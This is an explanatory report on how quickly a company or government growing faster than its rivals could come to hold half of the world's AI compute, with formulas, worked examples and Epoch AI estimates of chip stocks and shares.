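# How quickly a faster-growing actor could reach a majority of the world's AI compute

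## What a majority share of AI compute means and how it is counted

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's capacity, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who has it. An actor, such as a company or a government, has a majority share of AI compute when it holds more than half of the world total. Whether an actor has a majority depends a good deal on how the chips are counted and who is credited with them.

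Developers of AI models spend compute on research (trying out new methods), training (the long computation that sets a model's internal parameters from data) and inference (running the finished model to answer its users). In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for inference, which served around a billion people, and the other half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These uses compete for the same chips, so a lab with more compute can expand one without cutting back the others.

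### The H100-equivalent

A new chip may do several times the work of an old one, so AI compute is usually counted in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than in chips. One H100e is the capacity of one H100, a data-centre processor that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a coarse format precise enough for much AI work. To convert other chips, Epoch AI divides the chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead.

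AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the near future of AI, converts chips to H100e differently. It uses "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure from US export rules that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The two conversions agree for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but differ for others. For example, a hypothetical chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second in both formats would count as 0.51 H100e by 8-bit speed (1,000 / 1,979) and 1.01 H100e by TPP (1,000 × 16 / 15,800). The forecast also leaves out chips below a minimum score, set at about a quarter of the H100's.

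Both conversions use peak speed, which chips seldom reach in real work. A chip's usefulness also depends on the job, and Epoch AI cautions that H100e does not perfectly reflect real differences in performance between chip types. This matters most when two actors own different kinds of chip. Chip type also matters when a company discloses its capacity in megawatts of electrical power, as OpenAI has done, because chips differ in how much computing they do per megawatt. Epoch AI's documentation lists about 754 H100e per megawatt for Amazon's Trainium2 chip and about 977 for a typical mix of Nvidia and Google chips. An actor's share of the world's AI power can therefore differ from its share of the world's AI compute. Shares here are in H100e unless the text says otherwise.

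### Stock, additions, share and odds

The stock of AI compute at a given date can mean either all the compute that exists or only the compute in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, some of which had not yet been installed in data centres. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100e were running at that date. If it takes six months, about 12 million were.

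This choice directly affects any actor's share. An actor with 2 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 would hold 10% of the chips sold, but 12.5% of the chips in operation under the one-quarter assumption and 17% under the two-quarter assumption (this report's calculation, dividing 2 million by 20, 16 and 12 million). It is best to compare an actor's operating chips with the total in operation.

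The world total is an estimate. Epoch AI assembles it from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' work and press coverage, as described in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Sales usually enter the count when the chip maker books the revenue, which can happen when the chips reach a server assembler, before the final customer receives them. Epoch AI leaves out chip makers' unsold inventory, and its figure for Chinese compute excludes smuggled chips. A running total of sales also includes chips that their owners have since scrapped. None of these gaps looks large enough to turn a 20% share into a majority, though they would matter for an actor close to 50%.

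Additions are the compute newly sold or brought into operation during a period. Headlines often report an actor's share of additions where readers expect its share of the stock, and the two are easy to confuse. An actor can take half of additions and still hold well under half of the stock. Suppose the stock is 10 units and one actor has 2 of them. If 20 units are added the next year and the actor takes half, it then has 12 of 30 units, or 40%.

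A share is an actor's compute divided by the world total, including its own. Odds are an actor's compute divided by everyone else's. If an actor has 2 units and everyone else combined has 8, its share is 20% (2 / 10) and its odds are 0.25 (2 / 8). Odds equal the share divided by one minus the share, and the share equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

| Actor's units against everyone else's | Share | Odds |
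|---|---|---|
| 1 against 19 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 1 against 9 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 2 against 8 | 20% | 0.25 |
| 1 against 2 | 33% | 0.5 |
| 1 against 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 against 1 | 67% | 2 |

Odds are less familiar than shares, but they are easier to calculate with when compute grows. If the actor in the third row doubles its compute while nobody else adds any, its odds also double, from 0.25 to 0.5, but its share rises from 20% to 33%.

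### Why half

An actor with a majority of the world's AI compute has more than all other actors combined, so its odds (its share divided by everyone else's) exceed 1 and its rivals could not outmatch it even by pooling all their chips. An actor with 40% may be far ahead of every rival, but the rivals together hold 60%. The models an actor can train are much the same at 49% as at 51%. An actor can also lead with less than half. If compute is spread among many actors, the largest might have 15%.

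Holding half of the world's AI compute is also not the same as being able to dominate, and people disagree about how much the size of the share matters. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that on some measures of capability, which it calls "meek", an actor whose compute grows more slowly eventually catches up if its hardware and algorithms keep improving exponentially. A compute lead then delays rivals but doesn't shut them out permanently. The paper also says that catching up may take a long time and that some dangerous capabilities may not be meek. The essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates concentration in AI development, which compute shares can measure, from other kinds of concentration. For example, a few companies could develop most of the leading models while billions of people decide what to use them for.

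### Owners and users

Very often one company owns a chip and another uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, and Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among the cloud companies that rent it to them. Epoch AI therefore keeps separate data on owners and users, and counts a rented chip under the cloud company in the first and under the lab in the second. Adding a share from one set to a share from the other would count some chips twice.

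Labs inside large companies, by contrast, use less compute than their parent companies own. Google owns more AI compute than any other firm, but its lab, Google DeepMind, gets only part of it. According to Epoch AI, Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Other Google chips run advertising and search. Meta likewise uses a large part of its compute to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

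Renting changes an actor's share when compute is counted by user, but not when it is counted by owner. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e, from xAI, a rival developer. The deal moved compute from xAI to Anthropic without adding any chips. If the earlier actor with 2 units against 8 installs 1 newly made unit, it has 3 against 8, or odds of 0.375. If it instead rents 1 existing unit from somebody else, it has 3 against 7, or odds of 0.43. A lab with enough money can therefore gain share faster than chip production alone would allow, as long as others are willing to rent to it.

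Some compute is hard to assign under either count. For example, cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own services and sell access to their own customers. Epoch AI's documentation assigns this compute based on who pays for the chips and who receives the revenue. Anthropic pays for the chips behind such services and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI does not try to exclude them from Anthropic's total. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the chips that Microsoft used in this way and took only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch AI treats them as outside OpenAI's fleet. Including or excluding these chips can change a lab's estimate by 10% to 25%. A good argument for excluding them is that a lab may be unable to switch them to its own research. Ownership can also be hard to assign, because outside investors or data-centre developers may own part of a site associated with one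 technology company.

Whether to count compute by owner or by user depends on what one is worried about. The user decides what the chips do now, while the owner decides who gets them when the contract ends. That may be years away for the chips OpenAI rents, since its contracts are reportedly mostly long. An actor that owned most of the world's chips but rented out nearly all of them would have a majority by ownership and a very small share by use.

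### One actor or several

Most published estimates of a majority share of AI compute are for groups of owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These five compete with one another, and the largest, Google, had about a quarter of the world total. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI development as of 2024. Those chips belong mainly to private companies, and whether the US government could direct them all to one purpose depends on law and politics.

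Country figures are also ambiguous because a company based in one country can put its data centres in another. Epoch AI's category for China covers chips sold to companies based there, wherever the chips end up, and does not mean that the Chinese state owns them.

The forecast that comes closest to a single-actor majority is for two actors combined. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel (2026) expects the two labs to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years. He counts compute by who uses it, so the total includes capacity that other companies build and rent to the labs. If the two labs reached 52% and split it evenly, each would have 26%, or odds of 0.35, and the rest of the world, including its main competitor, would have nearly three times its compute. The two labs would hold a majority in the sense discussed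 here only if they merged or acted together.

### Growth factors and growth ratios

A growth factor is the number by which an amount of compute is multiplied in one year. An actor that goes from 2 units to 6 in a year has a growth factor of 3, written as 3x a year. This is 200% growth, because the actor has added 200% of its original amount. People often confuse the two notations, but 300% growth means 4x, not 3x.

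How fast an actor gains on everyone else depends on the ratio of their growth factors, not the difference. In the same invented world, the actor starts with 2 units against 8, so its odds are 0.25. If it grows 4x in a year and everyone else grows 3x, it has 8 units against 24, and its odds rise by a third, to 0.33. If it grows 2x while everyone else stays at 1x, it has 4 against 8, and its odds double to 0.5. The difference between the factors is 1 in both cases. If the actor grows 8x and the others 6x, the difference is 2, but the actor has 16 against 48 and its odds are again 0.33, because 8 / 6 equals 4 / 3.

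This number, the growth ratio, is the actor's growth factor divided by that of the group it competes with. Epoch AI uses it when it says that an actor whose compute quadruples while the world's triples is growing 33% faster. Quadrupling is 300% growth and tripling is 200% growth, so someone who compared those percentages could call the same gap "50% faster" and would badly overestimate how quickly the share changes.

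The growth ratio depends on whether the actor is compared with the rest of the world or with the world total, so the comparison has to be stated. Epoch AI's 33% compares the labs with the world total, which includes the labs. In the example of 8 units against 24, the actor grew by a factor of 4 and the rest of the world by a factor of 3, a ratio of 1.33. The world total grew from 10 units to 32, a factor of 3.2, so the actor's ratio to the world total is 1.25. For an actor with 1% of world compute, the two ratios are almost identical. The difference grows with the actor's share, so it matters for an actor approaching a majority.

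### The question

If a company or government starts with a modest share of the world's AI compute, and its compute grows by a larger factor each year than everyone else's, the crossing time is how long that actor takes to reach half. It depends on the actor's starting odds, its growth ratio, and whether it can keep growing faster for long enough. A regulator might choose a lower share as a warning threshold that would trigger scrutiny. Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of the investment firm Bridgewater, has suggested 5% of US or world compute, according to 杨 in *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*. The warning time, from crossing that threshold to reaching half, is how long anyone has to act before the actor holds more compute than everyone else combined.

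## The compound growth formula for reaching half

The crossing time is how long an actor's odds (its compute divided by everyone else's) take to rise from their starting value to 1. If the actor and the rest of the world each grow by a constant factor, a short formula gives this time. Calculations below without a named source are this report's own.

### Deriving the formula

The actor's compute grows by a factor of g each year, and everyone else's combined compute grows by a factor of r. Each year the odds are multiplied by g / r, the growth ratio against the rest of the world.

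Suppose an actor has 1 unit of compute and everyone else has 9, so its share is 10%. Its compute grows 4x a year while everyone else's grows 3x. After one year it has 4 units against 27, and after two it has 16 against 81. The ratio of its compute to everyone else's rises by a third each year, from 0.111 to 0.148 to 0.198. After seven years it has 16,384 units against 19,683, just short of half, and after eight it has 65,536 against 59,049, so it reaches half during the eighth year.

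To find the exact time, start from the fact that after t years the odds equal the starting odds multiplied by (g / r)^t. A starting share s, written as a fraction, gives starting odds of s / (1 − s). The actor reaches half when the odds equal 1:

(s / (1 − s)) × (g / r)^t = 1

Dividing both sides by the starting odds gives:

(g / r)^t = (1 − s) / s

The right-hand side is the number of times over that the odds have to grow, which is 9 for an actor starting at 10%. Taking logarithms of both sides brings t down from the exponent, and the crossing time is:

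t = ln((1 − s) / s) / ln(g / r)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, though any base gives the same answer. For the actor above, ln(9) is 2.197 and ln(4/3) is 0.288, so t is 7.6 years.

The same formula gives the time to reach any other share if (1 − s) / s is replaced by the target odds divided by the starting odds. For example, an actor going from 20% (odds of 0.25) to 80% (odds of 4) has to multiply its odds by 16.

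The formula also works when growth is uneven. The odds after several years are the starting odds multiplied by each year's growth ratio, in any order. A growth ratio of 2 in one year and 1 (keeping pace with the rest) in the next gives the same odds as a ratio of about 1.41 in both years. An actor that stops outgrowing the others keeps the share it has gained unless it starts growing more slowly than they do.

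### Crossing times

The table gives the crossing time in years for five starting shares and three growth ratios, all measured against the rest of the world.

| Starting share | Growth ratio 4/3 | Growth ratio 1.5 | Growth ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 7.6 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

At a growth ratio of 4/3, an actor that starts with a 5% share reaches half only 2.6 years later than one that starts with 10%, because each doubling of the odds takes 2.4 years, however small the odds are to begin with.

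Small errors in the growth ratio change the crossing time more than errors in the starting share do, especially when the ratio is close to 1. An actor with 20% of the world's compute takes 4.8 years to reach half if its compute grows 4x a year while everyone else's grows 3x. If it grows 3.5x instead, the ratio falls to 1.17 and the crossing takes 9.0 years. At a ratio of 1.1 it takes 14.5 years. Epoch AI puts the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15–20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. At a ratio of 4/3, starting from 15% rather than 20% lengthens the crossing time only from 4.8 years to 6.0. Epoch AI warns that the evidence is too thin to draw stable trend lines for either the labs' growth or the world's. Any crossing time of more than two or three years is therefore better read as what would happen if a given ratio held than as a forecast.

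### The S-shaped curve

The odds can grow without limit, but the share can't exceed 100%, so its growth eventually slows. An actor that grows a third faster than everyone else gains 1.6 percentage points in the year after it holds 5%, 2.9 points in the year after it holds 10%, and 5 points in the year after it holds 20%. The gain is largest around half, at about 7 points a year. After 90% it falls to 2.3 points, because the others have little share left to lose. A graph of the share against time is therefore S-shaped.

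The logarithm of the odds is simpler because it rises in a straight line. Multiplying the odds by 4/3 each year adds 0.288 to their logarithm each year. The actor reaches half when the line crosses zero, because odds of 1 have a logarithm of 0. In real data, if an actor's log odds have followed a straight line for several years, its growth ratio has been steady, and if the line is bending downwards, its advantage is shrinking.

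In 1971 Fisher and Pry used the same curve to describe how new technologies replace old ones, for example how synthetic fibres took over from natural ones. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, writes their formula in a form equivalent to:

share at time t = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(t − h)))

Here h is the time at which the new technology reaches half the market, and c sets how steep the curve is. In the crossing-time formula, h is the crossing time and c is ln(g / r). Fisher and Pry measured the speed of a replacement by its "takeover time", the time it takes to go from 10% of the market to 90%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 9 in that time, a factor of 81. An actor growing a third faster than the rest would take 15.3 years to go from 10% to 90%, and would reach half after 7.6 years.

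According to Marchetti and Nakicenovic's *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (1979), the basic assumption of Fisher and Pry's model is that once a new technology has replaced a few percent of the old one, it will go on to replace all of it along the same curve. This is a stronger claim than the crossing-time formula because it is about how technologies behave, and historical evidence could prove it wrong. The formula gives the date of a majority only if the growth ratio holds, and it provides no reason to expect that it will.

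Plots of the log odds also exaggerate changes at very small and very large shares, as Marchetti and Nakicenovic point out. Moving from 1% to 2% takes up as much of the graph as moving from 50% to 67%. Errors in small shares therefore have a large effect on crossing times. At a growth ratio of 4/3, an actor estimated to hold 5% that actually holds 4% will reach half 0.8 years later than expected. For an actor estimated to hold 30%, an error of one percentage point changes the crossing time by about two months.

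### When the rest contains a fast-growing rival

The formula treats everyone else as a single block with one growth factor. But the block contains companies that grow at different speeds, and the faster ones become a larger part of it over time. The block's growth factor therefore gradually rises even if no company speeds up.

Suppose an actor has 20% of world compute and grows 4x a year. A rival with 10% also grows 4x, and the remaining 70% grows 3x. In the first year, the combined compute of everyone except the actor grows 3.125x (from 80 units to 40 + 210 = 250). If that rate stayed the same, the actor would reach half after 5.6 years. But the rival makes up a growing share of that compute, so the combined growth rate rises and the actor takes 6.8 years. If the rival had also started with 20%, the actor would never reach half, because the two would always have equal amounts.

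Peterka extended Fisher and Pry's model to any number of competitors. If each competitor has a steady advantage or disadvantage, the logarithm of the ratio between any two of their shares follows a straight line over time, but the logarithm of the ratio between one share and all the others combined generally doesn't. So when a serious rival is growing about as fast as the actor, it is safer to project each large company separately and add up the projections than to use one growth factor for everyone else combined.

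### The rest of the world or the world total

The formula above compares the actor's growth with everyone else's, but published figures usually give the growth of the world total. The most common confusion in estimates of crossing times is over which of the two the actor's growth is being compared with.

In May 2026, Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, published an illustrative calculation that he called "naïve". He assumed that the top two labs together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's compute triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, and he calculated that it doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80% within five.

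When growth is compared with the total, the share itself is multiplied by the growth ratio each year, so the odds are not needed. If w is the growth factor of the world total, the crossing time is:

t = ln(0.5 / s) / ln(g / w)

For a starting share of 20% and a ratio of 4/3, the formula gives 3.2 years to reach half. After five years the share is 84%, which fits the rounded figure in the illustration. But the formula has no ceiling, and the share would pass 100% after 5.6 years, so the assumptions have to fail before then.

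If the two labs' compute grows 4x a year and the world's grows 3x, everyone else's growth has to slow each year. Suppose the world begins with 100 units, of which the labs have 20 and the others 80. After a year the world has 300 units and the labs have 80, so the others have 220, a 2.75x increase. The labs take a larger share of the new chips in each later year, and in the fifth year the others grow only about 1.3x, from 2,980 units to 3,820.

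The alternative assumption is that everyone else keeps growing 3x a year whatever the labs do. The ratio of the labs' compute to everyone else's then rises by a third each year, and the labs reach half of the total after 4.8 years and 80% after 9.6. The table compares the two assumptions, with the labs growing 4x a year in both.

| End of year | Labs' share if the world total grows 3x | Growth of everyone else that year | Labs' share if everyone else grows 3x | Growth of the world total that year |
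|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – | 20% | – |
| 1 | 27% | 2.75x | 25% | 3.20x |
| 2 | 36% | 2.64x | 31% | 3.25x |
| 3 | 47% | 2.45x | 37% | 3.31x |
| 4 | 63% | 2.10x | 44% | 3.37x |
| 5 | 84% | 1.28x | 51% | 3.44x |

Both versions describe labs that grow 4x a year in a world that grows "3x", but after five years the labs have 84% of compute if 3x is the growth of the total and 51% if it is the growth of the rest. The gap in time to reach half is smaller for actors that already have a large share. At a ratio of 4/3, an actor with 5% reaches half after 8.0 years by the comparison with the total and 10.2 by the comparison with the rest, while an actor with 40% takes 0.8 or 1.4 years. The two times never differ by more than the time the actor's odds (its share divided by everyone else's) take to double, which is 2.4 years at this ratio.

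A third answer lies between the two. Over the first year of the illustration, the total grows 3x but everyone else grows 2.75x. If the others kept growing 2.75x a year, the labs' growth ratio against them would be 1.45, and the labs would reach half after 3.7 years. This figure applies when the measured growth rate is for the world total and the other companies are assumed to carry on as they were. The others' growth rate is (w − s × g) / (1 − s), where s is the actor's share at the start of the year, which here gives (3 − 0.8) / 0.8 = 2.75.

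### Fixed and expandable chip supply

The two comparisons fit different views of how chip makers respond when a lab wants more chips. Comparing the lab's growth with that of the world total fits a fixed supply, meaning that the lab's orders don't change how many chips are made, even if production triples every year. Every extra chip the lab gets is then one that somebody else doesn't. Comparing the lab's growth with that of the rest of the world fits an expandable supply, in which chip makers produce more when the lab orders more, and everybody else gets as many chips as they would have anyway.

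In the short run, the supply of AI processors looks close to fixed. Each one needs a logic die (the part that does the calculations), high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and of high-bandwidth memory, by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Chip makers could in principle have diverted logic dies from other products, such as phones, but they had hardly any packaging or memory left to divert. Those two therefore probably limited production that year.

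Supply was still limited in 2026. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, ran its factories at 96.6% of capacity, according to S&P Global (2026). Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* that the company's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June that demand had exceeded what it could supply. In September, Chen (2026) described in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* how TSMC was reallocating its scarce capacity among customers, with more going to Amazon's chip unit. This is roughly what we would expect if supply were fixed, since customers would have to compete for the same capacity.

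Supply can clearly expand over several years. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could package 13,000–16,000 wafers (the discs on which chips are made) a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites industry talk that capacity would reach 200,000 or more in 2027, although packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive. TSMC also raised its planned investment for 2026 to $60–64 billion, well above what analysts had expected. Chip factories take longer to expand than packaging lines. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant factory upgrade takes about two years.

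A reasonable guess is therefore that supply is close to fixed for about two years and at least partly expandable after that. If the labs in the illustration grow 4x a year while the world total grows 3x a year, their share reaches 36% after two years. If the labs keep growing 4x a year and everyone else then grows 3x a year, whatever the labs order, the labs reach half after 4.1 years in all. That is between the 3.2 years for fixed supply and the 4.8 years for expandable supply. This is a rough estimate, since a lab that orders far ahead can influence what chip makers build, and a shortage can last longer than two years.

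The fixed-supply version also becomes less believable the longer it runs. The labs would need 30% of the world's new chips in the first year, 53% in the third and 95% in the fifth. In a sixth year they would need more chips than the world made, so they would have to take over chips already in use by other companies. That can happen on a small scale, as when Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from xAI. But Epoch AI notes that much of the world's compute is committed under long-term cloud contracts, and that it may be very difficult and expensive for the labs to keep increasing their share. Reaching half at 3.2 years requires much less, since the labs would take 71% of new chips in the fourth year. Reaching 84% would require nearly every other buyer to stop buying new chips.

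The labs may also not keep growing 4x. If their growth slows to 3x, the same as everyone else's, their share stays at 20%. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the leading labs will slow their compute growth, come to dominate the industry, or both.

The world's compute growth has also slowed since the illustration appeared, from the 3x it used to 2.6x in a recent year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the labs still grew 4x, the ratio of their growth to the world's would be 1.54, and they would reach half after 2.1 years instead of 3.2. This holds only if the slowdown affects everyone except the labs. If the same chip shortage limits the labs, their growth will slow too, and the ratio may not change much.

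Even the earliest of these dates is when two labs together would reach half. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had 10% and grew equally fast, neither could hold half until together they held all of the world's compute. Under the expandable-supply assumption, each lab's share would approach half but never reach it.

### Why the speed of overall growth drops out

The formula depends only on the ratio of the growth factors, so an actor growing 4x a year while everyone else grows 3x reaches half at the same time as one growing 1.33x while everyone else stays flat. An actor that starts with 2 units against everyone else's 8 takes 4.8 years in both cases, and its share follows the same path. By then, each side has about 1,600 units in the first case and 8 in the second.

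Economists who study competition between technologies have found something similar. Peterka notes that Fisher and Pry's model describes only the shares of a market and leaves out its total size, and he works out when this is justified. In his model, producers pay for their expansion out of their own profits. Suppose two firms sell the same product for $10, one makes it for $5 and the other for $6, and each needs $20 of investment for every extra unit it produces per year. The first firm earns $5 a unit, so it can expand by 25% a year, and the second can expand by 20%. If the price rises to $12, they expand by 35% and 30%. The market grows faster, but the gap between the firms is still 5 percentage points, and the cheaper firm gains share at the same speed as before. (These are continuous growth rates, for which the difference between two rates does the same job as the ratio of two growth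 factors.)

This fits AI labs only loosely. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for much of their compute with investors' money, while Peterka assumes that an established producer gets no lasting outside support. His simple result also assumes that every firm needs the same investment per unit. Without that assumption, the growth of the whole market affects how quickly shares change. The crossing-time formula takes the growth ratio as given, so it can't be used to work out whether keeping a growth factor a third higher than rivals' is easier in a market that triples every year than in one that stands still.

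## Why fast total growth lets shares change quickly

An actor can keep growing a third faster than everyone else much more easily when the world's compute triples every year than when it barely grows. After a year of tripling, most of the chips in existence are new, so the actor can gain share by buying a large part of them. When chip makers produce few new chips, the actor can gain share quickly only by taking over chips that other companies already have.

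### New chips as a part of the stock

Suppose the world's compute grows by a factor of G in a year (w in the earlier formula). For every unit at the start of the year, there are G units at the end, of which G − 1 are additions. Additions therefore make up (G − 1) / G of the year-end stock. That is two thirds if the stock triples, half if it doubles, 17% if it grows 1.2x and 9% if it grows 1.1x.

If the total stock of compute grows 3x a year, the last two years of additions make up 89% of it. This is why Epoch AI can start its sales data in 2022 without missing much. It estimates that the last two years of shipments would be a large majority of all AI compute even if no chip ever wore out.

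When the world's AI compute triples every year, existing holdings soon become a small share of the total. An actor with 40% that stops buying chips would have 13% after one year and 4% after two. If the total grew 1.2x a year, the actor would still have 33% after one year and 28% after two. With tripling, a majority can also disappear quickly, so an actor that wants to keep one must continue to acquire at least half of all new compute.

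### The update rule

Let s0 be the actor's share at the start of the year, and f its share of the year's additions. Out of every unit of compute in the world at the start, the actor holds s0. During the year the world adds G − 1 units for each unit it had, and the actor gets f × (G − 1) of them. Dividing what the actor now has by the new total, G, gives its share at the end of the year:

s1 = s0 / G + f × (1 − 1 / G)

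The first term is what remains of the actor's old share after the total has grown, and the second is the share it gains from new chips. In the earlier example, an actor with 2 of the world's 10 units takes half of 20 new ones, and the rule again gives 40% (0.2 / 3 + 0.5 × 2/3).

If world compute triples in a year (G = 3), an actor that starts with 10% of it can reach half by taking 70% of the additions (0.1 / 3 + 0.7 × 2/3 = 0.5). If world compute grows by only 20% (G = 1.2), the actor would reach just 25% even if it took all the additions.

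If f stays the same for several years, the share after t years is:

s(t) = f − (f − s0) / G^t

The share moves towards f, and each year the gap between the two shrinks by a factor of G. Additions are therefore an early signal of where a share of the stock is heading. An actor that always takes 45% of additions will never reach half of the stock, however fast the stock grows. If f is above half, the time to reach half is:

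t = ln((f − s0) / (f − 0.5)) / ln(G)

An actor that starts with 10% of the world's AI compute and takes 75% of additions reaches a majority in 0.9 years at G = 3 and 5.2 years at G = 1.2. In both cases the world's stock has to grow to 2.6 times its starting size, which takes longer when G is lower.

The actor needs a smaller share of the added compute if it has more time. When total compute triples each year (G = 3), going from 10% to half of the total requires 70% of the compute added over one year, 55% over two years, or 52% over three.

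Shares can also change little while the total grows quickly. According to Epoch AI, five companies, including Google and Amazon, owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. The total grew about eightfold in between, so their final share depended mostly on their share of additions. The update rule implies that they took about 72% of additions. Their combined share rose by only eight points because this was close to the share they already owned.

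### The fastest possible crossing

An actor can't get more than all of the new chips, so f can't exceed 1. If it takes all of them, everyone else's compute stays where it is, and the actor reaches half once the world total is twice what the others hold. For an actor that starts with 10 units against 90, that is when the total reaches 180, or 1.8 times its starting size. The shortest possible crossing time is therefore:

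t = ln(2 × (1 − s0)) / ln(G)

The table gives this minimum in months.

| Starting share | World stock grows 1.2x a year | 2x a year | 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42 | 11 | 7 |
| 10% | 39 | 10 | 6 |
| 20% | 31 | 8 | 5 |
| 30% | 22 | 6 | 4 |

When total compute grows quickly, an actor's starting share has little effect on how soon it could reach a majority. If the total grows 3x a year and the actor could buy all the new compute, starting at 5% rather than 20% would delay its majority by at most two or three months.

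No company has come close to buying every new AI chip, but one generation of chips has gained share at nearly this maximum speed. By Epoch AI's figures, Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, made up 3% of the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips in early 2023 and 49% a year later. Nvidia's total grew 1.9x over that year. The update rule also gives 49% if Hopper chips were the only additions (1 − 0.97 / 1.9). A company would find it harder to gain share this fast because it would have to outbid every other buyer, whereas buyers only had to prefer the newer product for Hopper's share to grow.

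The minimum applies only to new chips, so an actor that also takes over chips already in use, by renting them or through a merger, can reach a majority sooner.

### What a steady growth gap requires

The crossing-time formula starts from growth factors and the update rule from shares of additions, but they describe the same process. If an actor grows by a factor of g while the world total grows by G, it adds s0 × (g − 1) units for every G − 1 that the world adds. Its share of additions is then:

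f = s0 × (g − 1) / (G − 1)

If an actor's compute grows 4x in a year while the world total grows 3x, its share of the compute added that year must be 1.5 times its share of the total at the start of the year. The two labs in the earlier illustration would therefore need 30% of additions in the first year and more in each later year.

The same growth ratio is much harder to maintain when total compute grows more slowly. If the total grows 1.2x a year and the actor's compute grows 1.6x, the ratio is still 4/3, so the crossing-time formula still gives 3.2 years to go from 20% to half. But each year the actor must obtain a share of the added compute three times as large as its share of the total at the start of that year.

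| Year | Actor's share of the stock at the start | Additions needed at 4x against 3x | Additions needed at 1.6x against 1.2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 27% | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 36% | 53% | 107% |
| 4 | 47% | 71% | 142% |

By the third year, the actor in the slower-growing world would need more chips than chip makers produce, so it could reach half of the world's AI compute in 3.2 years only by taking over other companies' chips.

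If 3x is instead the growth of everyone else's compute, the same relationship holds for odds, the ratio of the actor's compute to everyone else's. The actor's additions divided by everyone else's are 1.5 times its odds at the start of the year. An actor with 20% of compute has odds of 0.25, so its additions are 0.375 times everyone else's, or 27% of all additions.

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Dylan Patel about the latter's forecast for OpenAI and Anthropic. Dwarkesh Patel argued that if compute grows fast enough, new compute soon makes up most of the total, so whoever takes most of the new chips will soon use most of all compute.

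### Retired chips

The calculation so far assumes that chips stay in use forever, but in practice they fail or their owners switch them off. If each actor retires the same fraction d of its chips during the year, the update rule still works with G replaced by G / (1 − d). Retirement makes shares change faster because chip makers have to replace the retired chips as well as supply the growth.

Chip retirements make shares change considerably faster when the total stock grows slowly. If the stock grows 1.2x a year (G = 1.2) and 20% of chips retire each year, shares change as fast as they would with 1.5x growth and no retirements. An actor that starts with 10% of the stock and takes 75% of additions then reaches half after 2.4 years, instead of 5.2 years without retirements.

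When the world's stock of AI chips grows quickly, hardly any chips are old enough to retire. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years. If every chip lasted exactly six years and the stock tripled annually, only about 0.3% of chips would retire each year. If the stock grew 1.2x a year, about 10% would. The table shows what share of the year-end stock was added that year under different lifetimes, assuming additions grow as fast as the stock.

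| Chip lifetime | Stock grows 1.2x a year | Stock grows 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| No retirement | 17% | 67% |
| Six years | 25% | 67% |
| Three years | 40% | 69% |

Nvidia's Volta generation of chips, introduced in 2017, fell from 95% of the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips in the third quarter of 2020 to 2% at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Only about a quarter of Volta's computing power had gone out of use by then. If all of it had stayed in use, Volta's share would still have been just under 3%, so almost all of the fall came from the nearly fortyfold growth of the total.

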